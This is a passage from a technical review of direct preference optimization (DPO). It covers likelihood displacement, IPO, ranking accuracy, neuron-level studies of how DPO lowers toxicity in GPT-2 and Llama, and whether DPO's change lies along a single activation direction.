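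Answers that appear in no pair are even less constrained. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) finds that, even with unlimited preference data, the DPO solution can be arbitrary for answers that the source of the data never produces. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) points out that DPO enforces the KL penalty only on the data, so it cannot guarantee a limit on how far the probabilities of other answers move from their old values. DPO matches RLHF only if the implicit reward is accurate for every possible answer to every prompt, which no supervised method can guarantee.

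The loss neither protects the old behaviour outside the training pairs nor requires it to change, so what happens there depends on the network. This counts against a simple reading of the surface-only claim. In an experiment with 64 prompts, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on a single pair also raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the chosen one, while the probability of unrelated answers hardly changed. A model trained to defend hens in one set of words should therefore become somewhat more likely to defend them in others.

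Generalization can also work against the raters' preferences. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, note that the derivation of DPO assumes each answer's probability can be adjusted separately. A real network has far fewer weights than there are possible answers, so it cannot change one probability without affecting others. DPO then finds the closest reward the network can express, which depends on which comparisons are most common in the data.

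In their example, the model starts out equally likely to give any of three answers, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so any change that makes the first answer more likely makes the second less likely. If most of the pairs compare the first answer with the third, DPO raises θ to fit them, and the second answer, which is the best, becomes the least likely. At θ = 0.5, the average reward has fallen from 2 to 1.88. This happens even with unlimited preference data from raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Ideal two-stage RLHF cannot reduce the average reward in this way.

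A network with billions of weights is far less rigid than this toy model, so the example proves only that such a failure is possible. In the hen model, a shift on some neglected question about farming could therefore be a side effect of weights that several answers share, rather than a reflection of the raters' preferences or of an older value.

### When raters are unanimous

The guarantee that the model can still give every old answer depends on finite rewards. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that it fails when everyone prefers one answer to another. The Bradley-Terry model can match that certainty only with an infinite difference in reward. The difference is still infinite after dividing by β, so the optimal model never gives the rejected answer, however strongly β is meant to keep it close to the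 reference model.

People may rarely all prefer the same answer, but a small sample of raters can easily be unanimous. Azar and colleagues consider an answer that 80% of people would prefer. If three people judge the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose that answer, and with only one rater there can be no disagreement. Chen and colleagues observe that most preference datasets use one rater per pair or publish only the majority's choice. Taken literally, then, the loss on a typical dataset is lowest when the model gives the rejected answers zero probability.

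RLHF is less exposed to this problem because, in practice, its reward model never reaches the infinite scores that would fit the data best. Developers also regularize the reward model to keep its scores moderate. Azar and colleagues argue that this imperfect fit helps keep the final model close to the reference model, and that DPO loses this benefit by dropping the reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), gives the margin a target instead of rewarding ever larger ones. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which also adopts IPO because DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit, writes the loss for each pair as

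( log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) − 1/(2β) )².

With β = 0.5 the target is 1, so the odds of the chosen answer should rise by a factor of e (about 2.72). Even if every rater agreed, the model that opposed cages 10% of the time would reach only 23% under IPO, compared with 100% under DPO. IPO's best solution has an explicit formula, which *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses to separate the influence of the reference model from that of the answers developers choose to compare.

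According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), however, IPO limits the ratio between two answers' probabilities but not the change in either one. Both probabilities could fall a long way together without affecting the loss.

Experiments support part of the objection. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β. The summaries improved as the models moved away from their references, then got worse. At low β, the models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. At the same β, IPO generally kept models closer to the reference than DPO did, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline in quality. But β clearly affected how far the DPO models moved, which it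 would not do if they had reached the extreme solution Azar and colleagues describe. Real training runs stop long before that point, so much of what preserves old answers in practice may be early stopping and small learning rates rather than the penalty in the objective.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

DPO loss can also fall while the chosen answer loses probability, as in the pair worked through earlier. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and study where the lost probability goes. They had three small models respond to a statement with a single word of agreement or disagreement, and ran DPO on one prompt at a time.

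In some cases the change was harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that became more likely included lowercase "yes", so the answer changed more in spelling than in meaning. Other pairs reversed the meaning. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

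The network computes a hidden vector h for each position in a text. Its last step scores every word in the vocabulary by taking the inner product of h with a vector stored for that word, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. For one-word answers, DPO pushes h in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's, so any component the two vectors share cancels out.

In an invented example, each word's vector is a single number for how strongly the word expresses disagreement, with "Never" at 3, "No" at 2 and "Yes" at −2. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives −1, so training pushes h toward agreement. One unit of that push changes the scores by −3 for "Never", −2 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". This raises the score of "No" relative to "Never", as the pair required, but it also raises the score of "Yes" relative to both.

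For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨S_w, S_l⟩ − ‖S_w‖²,

where S_w and S_l are the sums of the hidden vectors for the chosen and rejected answers. A higher score predicts more displacement. To test it, they sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained models on groups of 512 pairs with similar scores. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen answers lost. In the groups with low scores, the chosen answers became more likely. Counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the outcome.

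Displacement can weaken the behaviour that developers want to strengthen. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and trained them to refuse more. The models had written the answers in each pair themselves, so for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores avoided the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the chosen answer's probability, also avoided the drop but raised refusal rates less.

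DPO raises the probability of answers whose vectors line up with the difference between the chosen and rejected ones, whether or not the model leaned toward those answers before. A drop in refusals could therefore come from this alignment rather than from an underlying willingness to help with harmful requests. Answers that were already fairly likely need a smaller increase to become common, so the two explanations can be hard to tell apart from behaviour alone.

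Researchers have since proposed other causes of displacement and other remedies. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality* suggests that training on one preference pair can interfere with the chosen answers in others. This may make displacement worse, but it cannot be the whole cause, since Razin and colleagues found displacement when training on a single pair. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to the lack of normalization in the implicit reward and adds a term meant to conserve the total probability of the two answers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for alternatives to KL divergence that would prevent displacement. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), adding an SFT term largely prevented the chosen answers' probability from falling. The same paper cites a study by Li in which none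 of 20 DPO variants reliably beat the original, so a remedy for displacement may not make a model better overall.

The chosen answers can lose probability even when training is improving the model. If developers first fine-tuned the reference model on those answers, they are typical of what it writes, so almost any movement away from it makes them less likely on average. In Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 summarization experiments, quality at first improved as the chosen answers lost probability, and declined only after they had lost a good deal.

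Feng and colleagues reached a related conclusion from the loss alone, that DPO teaches a model to avoid rejected answers faster than it teaches it to give chosen ones. Let x₁ be the chosen answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and x₂ the same ratio for the rejected answer. The loss for one pair is then

−log( x₁^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β) ),

and its slope with respect to x₁ is x₂/x₁ times as steep as its slope with respect to x₂. Once the chosen answer has doubled in probability and the rejected one has halved, that ratio is one quarter.

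The argument by Feng and colleagues is weaker than it looks. It relies on the loss's slopes with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, but training adjusts weights, and the slopes with respect to log-probabilities are equal in size. The argument also assumes that the chosen answer becomes more likely, whereas under displacement it becomes less likely, and they ran no experiments. A simpler asymmetry supports their conclusion for short answers. If the chosen answer starts with a probability of 60%, that probability can grow by a factor of at most 1.67, while the rejected answer's probability can shrink by any factor. This limit hardly matters for long answers, which usually start with very low probabilities.

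### Why DPO seldom reverses a ranking

Chen and colleagues also compared trained models with their formula. They counted a pair as correctly ranked when a model made the chosen answer at least as likely as the rejected one. After an adjustment for length, the open model Zephyr 7B DPO ranked 54% of the pairs in one dataset correctly. The formula gave a median of 98% for perfect training over a range of values for β.

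To see how this gap arises, they trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogues. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's wrong rankings by the time held-out loss was lowest. It had mostly widened the margins on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

The DPO loss on a pair of answers can fall while the model still ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one. Let c be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer minus its log-probability for the chosen one. Chen and colleagues proved that the model ranks the pair correctly only once its loss on that pair is down to −log σ(βc). The loss starts at 0.693. With β = 0.1 and c = 2, as in the hen model's pair, it has to fall only to 0.598. With c = 50, a gap that two long answers can easily have, it has to fall to 0.0067.

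The gradient from a pair the reference model ranks wrongly also shrinks as training proceeds. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes how such a reference model moves the loss toward its flat region, where gradients are small. With c = 50, the pair's weight in the gradient drops from 0.5 to 0.007 by the time the two answers are equally likely, so the pair has almost stopped affecting training before the order changes.

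This persistence is weaker evidence than it looks that DPO leaves a model's old preferences in place, because the ranking compares only two particular texts. The hen model could argue for a cage ban in thousands of ways, and its stance depends on their combined probability. It could favor the ban in most of its answers and still assign a long, awkwardly worded defence of hens a lower probability than a short remark about cheap eggs. Length alone can decide such a comparison, because each additional word lowers a text's probability. Chen and colleagues do not recommend the measure as a test of quality. They found that rankings and the rate at which a judge preferred the model's answers rose together only while the model stayed near its reference. Further away, rankings kept improving as the answers got worse.

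### The same outputs from different networks

All of these arguments concern the probabilities of answers. The DPO loss depends on a network only through those probabilities, so two networks that assign the same probabilities have the same loss, even if they compute them differently. For example, doubling every hidden vector in the network's last step and halving every word's vector leaves all the scores unchanged. Adding the same constant to every answer's score also leaves the probabilities unchanged, which Azar and colleagues use in a proof about IPO.

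Networks with equal outputs can differ in more important ways, including how they compute those outputs. The model that went from opposing cages 10% of the time to 45% could have changed in at least two ways. In one version, the layers that produced "support" still do, and a later layer adds a vector that partly offsets their output. In another, training has rewritten those layers so that the price of eggs matters less. Both versions match the formula exactly on this question, but they could respond differently to activations patched in from the old model, or to a question about fish farms. Short training runs with small learning rates may favor the version that leaves more of the old network intact. That tendency would come from the optimizer and the starting weights, since the loss is the same for both.

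## Neuron-level studies: how DPO reduces toxic output

Two networks can produce the same outputs through different computations, so researchers have to look inside a trained model to see what DPO changed. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, located neurons that push GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) toward insults and obscenities. They then used DPO to make the model less toxic, compared the network before and after, and concluded that DPO had left the toxic neurons in place but moved the network's activity away from the states that trigger them. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, tested this explanation and found that the toxic neurons account for only part of the effect.

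### Neurons that promote toxic words

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers. Each contains an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a block of 4,096 neurons. Every neuron has two vectors, a key k and a value v. It takes the inner product of its key with the residual stream x, passes the result through a function σ to get its activation m, and adds m times its value vector to the stream:

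m = σ(k · x), and the neuron adds m · v.

In GPT-2, σ is the GeLU function, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers no lower than about −0.17. Because the network scores words by inner products, researchers can use a neuron's value vector to work out which words the neuron makes more likely when its activation is positive.

To find the toxic neurons, Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments labeled for toxicity. The probe used the residual stream in the last layer, averaged over each comment, and classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. The closest, in layer 19, promotes common swear words. Another, in layer 12, promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

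To test whether the network uses these directions, the researchers gave GPT-2 1,199 prompts known to draw out extremely toxic continuations and scored the results with Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector. The unmodified model scored 0.453. Subtracting a multiple of the layer-19 neuron's value vector from the stream in the last layer lowered the score to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's own direction lowered it to 0.245. These drops show that the directions influence how toxic the output is, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

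### What DPO changed in GPT-2

Lee and colleagues built their preference pairs using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The chosen continuation was GPT-2's own, with the model taking its most likely word at each step. They produced the rejected continuation with PPLM, a technique that shifts a model's activations while it writes to give the text some attribute, in this case toxicity as measured by their own probe. They made 24,576 pairs but ended training after about 6,700, when the loss on held-out pairs stopped improving.

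The toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose slightly on Wikipedia articles, from 21.7 to 23.3.

DPO barely changed the model's weights. Lee and colleagues compared each set of parameters before and after training by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and every score was above 0.99, including those for the key and value vectors of the toxic neurons. If triggered after DPO, one of these neurons would still add nearly the same vector to the residual stream, but their activations on the test prompts had dropped.

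The explanation Lee and colleagues offer is an offset in the residual stream. Each neuron has an activation region, the set of stream vectors that give it a positive activation. The offset is the difference between the two models' streams at the same place in the network,

δ = x_DPO − x_GPT-2.

At layer 19, the offset was similar from prompt to prompt, and it moved the stream out of the regions that activate toxic neurons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the inner product of a toxic neuron's key with the stream was 3 before DPO, which gives an activation of about 3.0. If the offset lowers the inner product by 3.5 to −0.5, the activation falls to −0.15. The neuron's weights haven't changed, but it now makes swear words very slightly less likely.

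Lee and colleagues traced the offset to the value vectors of neurons in earlier layers. To their surprise, most of these vectors had moved in the direction opposite to the offset. They still produce the offset because most neurons are inactive on any given text, and GeLU gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation. If training changes a neuron's value vector by Δ and its activation is −0.1, the change adds −0.1Δ to the stream, which points opposite to Δ. Each contribution is tiny, but nearly 78,000 neurons come before layer 19, and together they shift the stream far enough.

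This is close to what a surface-only change to the network would look like. Lee and colleagues suggest that the changes were small and spread out because of the KL penalty. They contrast this with Jain and colleagues' study, where ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic tasks produced localized "wrappers" in a model's late layers. But the penalty acts on the probabilities of answers, not directly on weights, and the experiment did not vary it. The training settings are a simpler explanation. Training on 6,700 pairs in batches of four takes about 1,700 updates, and at a learning rate of one millionth, the weights were unlikely to move far under any loss.

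### Llama 2 and the attempt to reverse the change

Lee and colleagues also found that a small intervention inside the DPO-trained GPT-2 returned its toxicity to 0.458, about its level before DPO. They think this explains why users and attackers can so easily get aligned models to misbehave.

Lee and colleagues first reported these results in a preprint that covered only GPT-2 medium. The version they published at the machine learning conference ICML adds Llama 2 7B. In Llama 2, unlike in GPT-2, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, both computed from the residual stream. One of them acts as a gate, so when it is close to zero, the neuron adds almost nothing to the stream, whatever the other number is.

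DPO lowered Llama 2's toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138, and again the weights barely changed. For the toxic neurons, both the gate and the number it multiplies fell, which switched the neurons off. The paper does not trace which weight changes caused this. The shift in earlier value vectors that explained the offset in GPT-2 did not appear in Llama 2. Toxic neurons therefore survive DPO in both models, but the detailed account of the offset is based only on GPT-2.

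The reversal was also much weaker in Llama 2. Two interventions raised toxicity to 0.217 and 0.244, well below the original 0.359. The interventions may have reached too few neurons, or DPO may have changed something in Llama 2 that they could not undo. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

### Are the toxic neurons enough?

If DPO works by silencing toxic neurons, silencing them in the original model should have the same effect. In the first version of their study, a 2024 workshop paper, Yang and colleagues tried this with Lee and colleagues' GPT-2 models, prompts and probe. Setting the activations of the 200 most toxic neurons to zero lowered the toxicity score only from 0.453 to 0.405, whereas DPO lowered it to 0.208.

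Many of these neurons already had slightly negative activations, which reduced toxicity, so setting them to zero removed that effect. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on neurons with positive activations only. Silencing 200 of them gave a score of 0.366, and silencing 2,000 gave 0.319 but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. They also used activation patching, setting every toxic neuron that DPO had made less active to its level after DPO. This lowered the score to 0.335, a drop just under half as large as DPO's.

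They also object to the reversal experiment. They argue that the intervention raised the toxic neurons' activity far above its level before DPO, so it probably worked much as adding a steering vector would. Their own results support this. At two milder strengths, the same intervention raised toxicity to 0.487 and 0.555, higher than the model had scored before DPO. At the original strength, they measured a perplexity of 37.3, whereas Lee and colleagues had reported 23.3, no worse than without the intervention. The reversal therefore shows that the toxic neurons can still produce toxic text when activated strongly enough, but not that lowering their activity was the main way DPO reduced toxicity.

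In an expanded 2025 version, Yang and colleagues also analyzed Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In patching tests, the 256 most toxic neurons accounted for about 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. Stricter definitions of a toxic neuron gave 0.4% to 19.7%. These figures are lower than the workshop paper's "just under half" partly because the earlier test patched every dampened toxic neuron in GPT-2, while the new tests patched a few hundred.

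### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron writes in the probe's direction. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction, a neuron's contribution to reducing toxicity is

(m_before · v_before − m_after · v_after) · u,

averaged over the test prompts. A layer's neurons simply add their vectors to the stream, so these contributions can be summed.

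DPO changed the activations of neurons throughout the network. Between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less toxicity after DPO, and the rest contributed more. In the workshop paper's analysis of GPT-2, the helpful changes added up to 48.0 on this scale and the harmful ones to 40.8, for a net reduction of only 7.2. The size of a neuron's activation change barely correlated with how toxic the neuron was. Yang and colleagues call the shifts "largely random", with a small net shift toward lower toxicity.

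The researchers sort the neurons that contributed less toxicity after DPO into four groups. A neuron's contribution depends on whether its value vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether its activation is positive or negative. In the invented numbers below, every value vector has a component of either +1 or −1 in the toxic direction.

| Group | Component of value vector | Activation before and after DPO | Toxicity written before and after DPO |
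|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, positive activation | +1 | 0.50, then 0.40 | 0.50, then 0.40 |
| Toxic, negative activation | +1 | −0.05, then −0.10 | −0.05, then −0.10 |
| Anti-toxic, positive activation | −1 | 0.50, then 0.60 | −0.50, then −0.60 |
| Anti-toxic, negative activation | −1 | −0.10, then −0.05 | 0.10, then 0.05 |

Lee and colleagues described the toxic neurons with positive activations. Anti-toxic neurons with negative activations also add a little toxicity, because their value vectors point away from toxicity and the negative activation reverses them. DPO reduces this effect by moving the activation closer to zero. Such small effects matter because negative activations are common, occurring in about 87% of GPT-2's neurons and about half of the neurons in the other three models.

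In the workshop paper, the helpful changes totaled 48.0. Toxic neurons with positive activations accounted for 31.8% of that total, and anti-toxic neurons with negative activations for 37.3%. The other two groups, which push against toxicity, made up the remaining 30.9%. These percentages measure movement along the probe's direction and do not translate directly into toxicity scores. The balance varies between models. In Llama 3.1, each group contains about a quarter of the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell, while in GPT-2 half of those neurons are anti-toxic with negative activations.

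### The patching test

Yang and colleagues checked this account by setting neurons in each original model to their activations after DPO, adding one group at a time. Toxicity fell further with each group. The table shows the scores after patching all four groups and after patching only the neurons that wrote more toxicity after DPO.

| Model | Original | After DPO | Original with all four groups patched | Original with harmful changes patched |
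|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.139 | 0.853 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.221 | 0.138 | 0.611 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.278 | 0.536 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.686 |

GPT-2's starting score is 0.545 here but 0.453 in the earlier experiments, so scores can be compared only within the table. Yang and colleagues report a second score for Mistral after DPO, 0.191, but patching does better than that too.

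Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral. Patching had an advantage because it copied the DPO changes that lower toxicity and left out those that raise it. In Llama and Gemma, it still reduced toxicity slightly less than DPO did. Some of DPO's effect in those models may come from the attention parts, which the neuron groups leave out. Patching also reduced the overlap between the models' continuations and real Wikipedia text in all four models, while DPO had largely preserved it.

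The test is partly circular. Yang and colleagues chose the neurons because their changes moved the stream away from the probe's direction, so copying those changes was bound to move it that way. What the test adds is that this movement really does lower toxicity scores, and by about as much as DPO. It does not show that the four groups are natural units of the network. The grouping depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2, roughly corresponding to strong insults and obscenities, milder insults and sexual terms, about 75% of value vectors pointed toward toxicity on at least one and away from it on another. (Whether one direction can capture DPO's whole effect is a separate question, taken up in the next section.)

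Another experiment avoids some of this circularity because it uses no information from a DPO-trained model. Yang and colleagues took the 55% of neurons in each group that aligned best with the probe and shifted their activations by 1% in the direction that reduces toxicity. The resulting toxicity scores matched DPO's in Llama and were lower than DPO's in the other three models. Very small shifts in about half of a network's neurons can therefore reduce toxicity as much as DPO does.

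### Where the two accounts agree and differ

Both studies describe DPO as making many small changes while leaving in place the mechanisms that produce toxic output. Lee and colleagues measured the weights directly. Yang and colleagues accept that finding and conclude that DPO only thinly masks harmful abilities from pretraining. The two accounts have more in common than their disagreement suggests, since the offset in GPT-2 comes from thousands of neurons.

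Lee and colleagues argue that the shift in the residual stream lowers toxicity by keeping a limited set of toxic neurons from firing in later layers. Yang and colleagues instead attribute most of the effect to the shift itself, because a stream with less of the toxic direction in it makes toxic words less likely whether or not those neurons fire. The patching results support Yang and colleagues' view, at least on where most of the reduction comes from.

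The difference matters to anyone who wants a more durable change. Lee and colleagues ask whether training could eliminate the toxic regions instead of bypassing them. That is realistic if a few hundred neurons produce most of the toxic output. If Yang and colleagues are right, silencing those neurons would leave much of the toxicity in place. They also suggest that a small disturbance anywhere in the network, not only among its toxic neurons, might bring toxic output back.

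### Evidence from chat models

Lee et al. and Yang et al. studied base models with up to 8 billion parameters. Two papers from 2026 examine the internals of models already trained to follow instructions, but neither repeats the toxicity experiment.

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied DPO and five other preference methods to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, using UltraFeedback. They compared the models before and after training with a crosscoder, a tool that learns a common set of features from two networks' activations and finds each feature's direction in each network. Most features were present both before and after DPO, which fits the view that DPO preserves existing mechanisms. But DPO also changed the directions of shared features, and in two of the three models a linear probe became worse at telling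 chosen answers from rejected ones.

The rotation raises a question about the toxicity studies, because Yang and colleagues assume that the probe's direction means the same thing before and after DPO. But the evidence from Sinha and colleagues is also limited, because they trained only small matrices added to the attention layers, so the neurons' weights could not change. Their results therefore don't show whether ordinary DPO leaves those weights unchanged in a chat model. They also describe their analysis as diagnostic, since they did not intervene on the activations to test which changes affected the output.

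*Where Does Toxicity Live?* (Beniwal and Singh, 2026) compared the activations of five small models on toxic and neutral prompts. Each model showed clear differences, but not in the same place. They were strongest in the early layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, while a related method pointed to the late layers of Llama 3.2 3B. The study did not compare models before and after DPO. A model also has to recognize a toxic prompt to refuse it, so such differences in a chat model do not show that a toxic leaning has survived its training.

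### From toxic words to values

These studies show that GPT-2 still has neurons that can promote toxic words after DPO training. This is evidence that the model keeps the ability to produce toxic text, but not that it is still disposed to do so. The studies therefore don't establish that DPO leaves a model's values in place and only makes its answers polite.

However, the experiment suggests that DPO did change the model's dispositions. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 on continuations of Wikipedia sentences, yet its toxicity score fell by more than half on prompts known to provoke toxic text. The change in behaviour therefore carried over to prompts unlike those used in training.

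Toxicity is also a property of text, and a detector can score it without knowing what the writer values. The hen model's remark that cheap eggs matter more is dismissive, but a detector probably wouldn't flag it. DPO could remove every insult from that model's answers without changing its view of hens, or reverse its view and leave its tone the same. The search for toxic neurons worked because their value vectors promote recognizable words. People argue for and against cages in much the same words, so a position on animal welfare has no such vocabulary, and it may not correspond to any identifiable set of neurons.

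The preference pairs limit the inference further. Lee and colleagues used the same toxicity probe to generate the rejected answers and to find the toxic neurons. The pairs therefore differed mainly along the direction they later examined, whereas answers that people write or judge differ in many ways. GPT-2 had also written the chosen answers itself, picking its most likely word each time, so DPO only had to make toxic text rarer, without teaching the model anything new. If the chosen answers defended a position the model almost never takes, DPO might have to make more than slight changes to its activations.

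## Whether DPO's change is a single direction in the network

Neuron-level studies describe DPO as many small changes that add up to a shift in the residual stream. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that this shift is almost the same vector for every prompt, and that DPO does little more than add it to the model's activations. They conclude from this that DPO teaches models "to Behave, not to Believe", a phrase from the preprint's title. The claim that the change follows one direction can be tested inside a network, but the conclusion about belief needs a further argument, because a change along one direction could still matter a great deal.

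### The derivation

The network's last step gives each word y the score h · e_y, where h is the last hidden state and e_y is the word's stored vector, known as its output embedding. The word's probability is exp(h · e_y) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all words. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers are single words, w and l. When one log-probability is subtracted from the other, the sum cancels:

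log π(w|x) − log π(l|x) = h · (e_w − e_l).

If c is the same difference under the reference model, the DPO loss for the pair is −log σ( β[ h · (e_w − e_l) − c ] ), and its gradient with respect to h is

∇_h L = −β · σ( −β[ h · (e_w − e_l) − c ] ) · (e_w − e_l).

Everything before the last bracket is a single negative number, so lowering the loss pushes h in the direction e_w − e_l, whatever the value of h, as in Razin and colleagues' account of likelihood displacement. Raina and colleagues call e_w − e_l the preference vector.

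The algebra is correct, but it relies on three assumptions. First, it covers only the last hidden state. A gradient at an earlier layer passes back through all the later layers, whose response depends on the prompt. Second, it treats the output embeddings as fixed. The researchers froze them in these experiments, but developers don't always do so. Third, it compares two words that follow exactly the same text.

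*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026), a preprint that starts from this derivation, notes that for answers longer than one word, the identity is exact only where the two answers first diverge. If one answer begins "The state should ban cages" and the other "The state should leave farmers alone", the identity is exact for "ban" against "leave". After that, the preceding text differs between the two answers, so their hidden states differ and the sums no longer cancel.

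Training also changes weights rather than changing hidden states directly. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* had already equated preference training with steering in 2024, but only for a single step on a simpler loss, and it assumed that this step moves each hidden representation directly along its gradient. In a real network, training can move hidden states only by changing weights that all prompts share, which limits how far each state can move.

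### Different pairs have different directions

Even for one-word answers, the formula gives one direction per pair of words. Suppose the hen model's preference data includes the question "Should the state ban cages for hens?", with "Yes" as the chosen answer, and "Is it acceptable to keep hens in cages?", with "No" as the chosen answer. Both answers favor the hens, but the first pair pushes h along e_Yes − e_No and the second pushes it in the opposite direction, so no fixed vector could help with both.

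Adding a fixed vector v to h at the last layer adds the same amount, v · e_y, to the score of word y for every prompt. Each word therefore gets a fixed bonus or penalty. This could make a model more polite, but it could not make the model refuse dangerous requests while answering harmless ones.

Raina and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They write that the combined update lies in the space spanned by the directions of all the pairs, and that it becomes low-rank (built from only a few independent directions) if the pairs' directions cluster around a few attributes such as helpfulness and honesty. Experiments are needed to show whether they do. Raina and colleagues computed the gradient at many points around a hidden state and found that the gradients were all parallel, but this is not evidence of clustering, because the formula guarantees that result for any given pair of words.

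### Tests of rank, addition and inversion

The main experiments use Llama 2 7B, trained with DPO on two public preference datasets, OASST1 and Anthropic's dialogues. For each held-out prompt, Raina and colleagues subtracted the original model's last-layer hidden state from the trained model's. They averaged these shifts and measured each one's cosine similarity to the average, which was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96.

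This is the best evidence in the preprint, since unrelated shifts would have had cosines near zero. It does not rule out changes specific to a prompt, however. With a cosine of 0.92, the part of a shift perpendicular to the average is 39% as long as the whole shift, and at 0.96 it is 28%.

The researchers also arranged all the shifts in a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. In the upper layers, from about layer 22, the second-largest value was typically less than a tenth of the largest, both in Llama 2 and in a smaller Mistral model. One direction therefore dominated, and the rest was spread thinly over many others. This result largely repeats the cosine test, because the researchers did not subtract the average shift before computing the singular values, and a large average will always dominate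 such a matrix.

The addition test added a multiple of the preference vector to the original model's hidden states. As the multiple grew, a language model judge rated the answers as better aligned, and toxicity fell. Past a moderate strength, the text began to drift from the request. The inversion test subtracted a multiple λ of the average direction from the DPO model's hidden states. The DPO model's scores fell steadily as λ grew and came close to the original model's at about λ = 1.

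Inversion does not prove that one vector holds everything DPO taught. If nearly every shift resembles the average, subtracting the average must bring the hidden state back near where it was, and since only the frozen output layer comes afterwards, the original answers must return too. The test would be more informative if the vector came from the word embeddings alone, because nothing would then guarantee that λ = 1 is the right amount to subtract. The preprint uses the same symbol for an average of embedding differences and the average shift, as though they were the same. It also reports no control with a random vector of equal length.

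The training set-up may explain part of the result. Raina and colleagues describe starting from a pretrained model and mention no SFT stage, so DPO may have had to turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions, a change that is much the same for every prompt. They also set β to 1, above the usual range. They appear to measure one hidden state per prompt, just before the answer begins, and assistants tend to open their answers in similar ways. A DPO run after SFT, with measurements throughout the answers, would be a harder test.

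### How one direction can come from changes everywhere

A shared direction is compatible with the neuron-level finding that DPO makes small, largely random changes throughout the network, because the neurons' contributions add up. In an invented example, DPO changes the contribution of each of 10,000 neurons. Each change has a part of length 0.01 in a direction common to all of them and a part of length 0.1 in a random direction of its own. The random part is ten times as large, so nobody could find the common direction by looking at one neuron. When the changes are added up, the common parts reach a length of 100, while the random parts mostly cancel and reach only about 10. The total points almost exactly in the common direction, with a cosine of 0.995.

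The weights show a similar contrast. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after preference training or reinforcement learning, and counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by at most 0.00001. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in Tülu 3 8B and 95.2% in Tülu 3 70B. SFT typically left 6% to 15% unchanged. Some of the weights counted as unchanged after DPO may have received updates too small to register, because the models store numbers in a format that rounds heavily.

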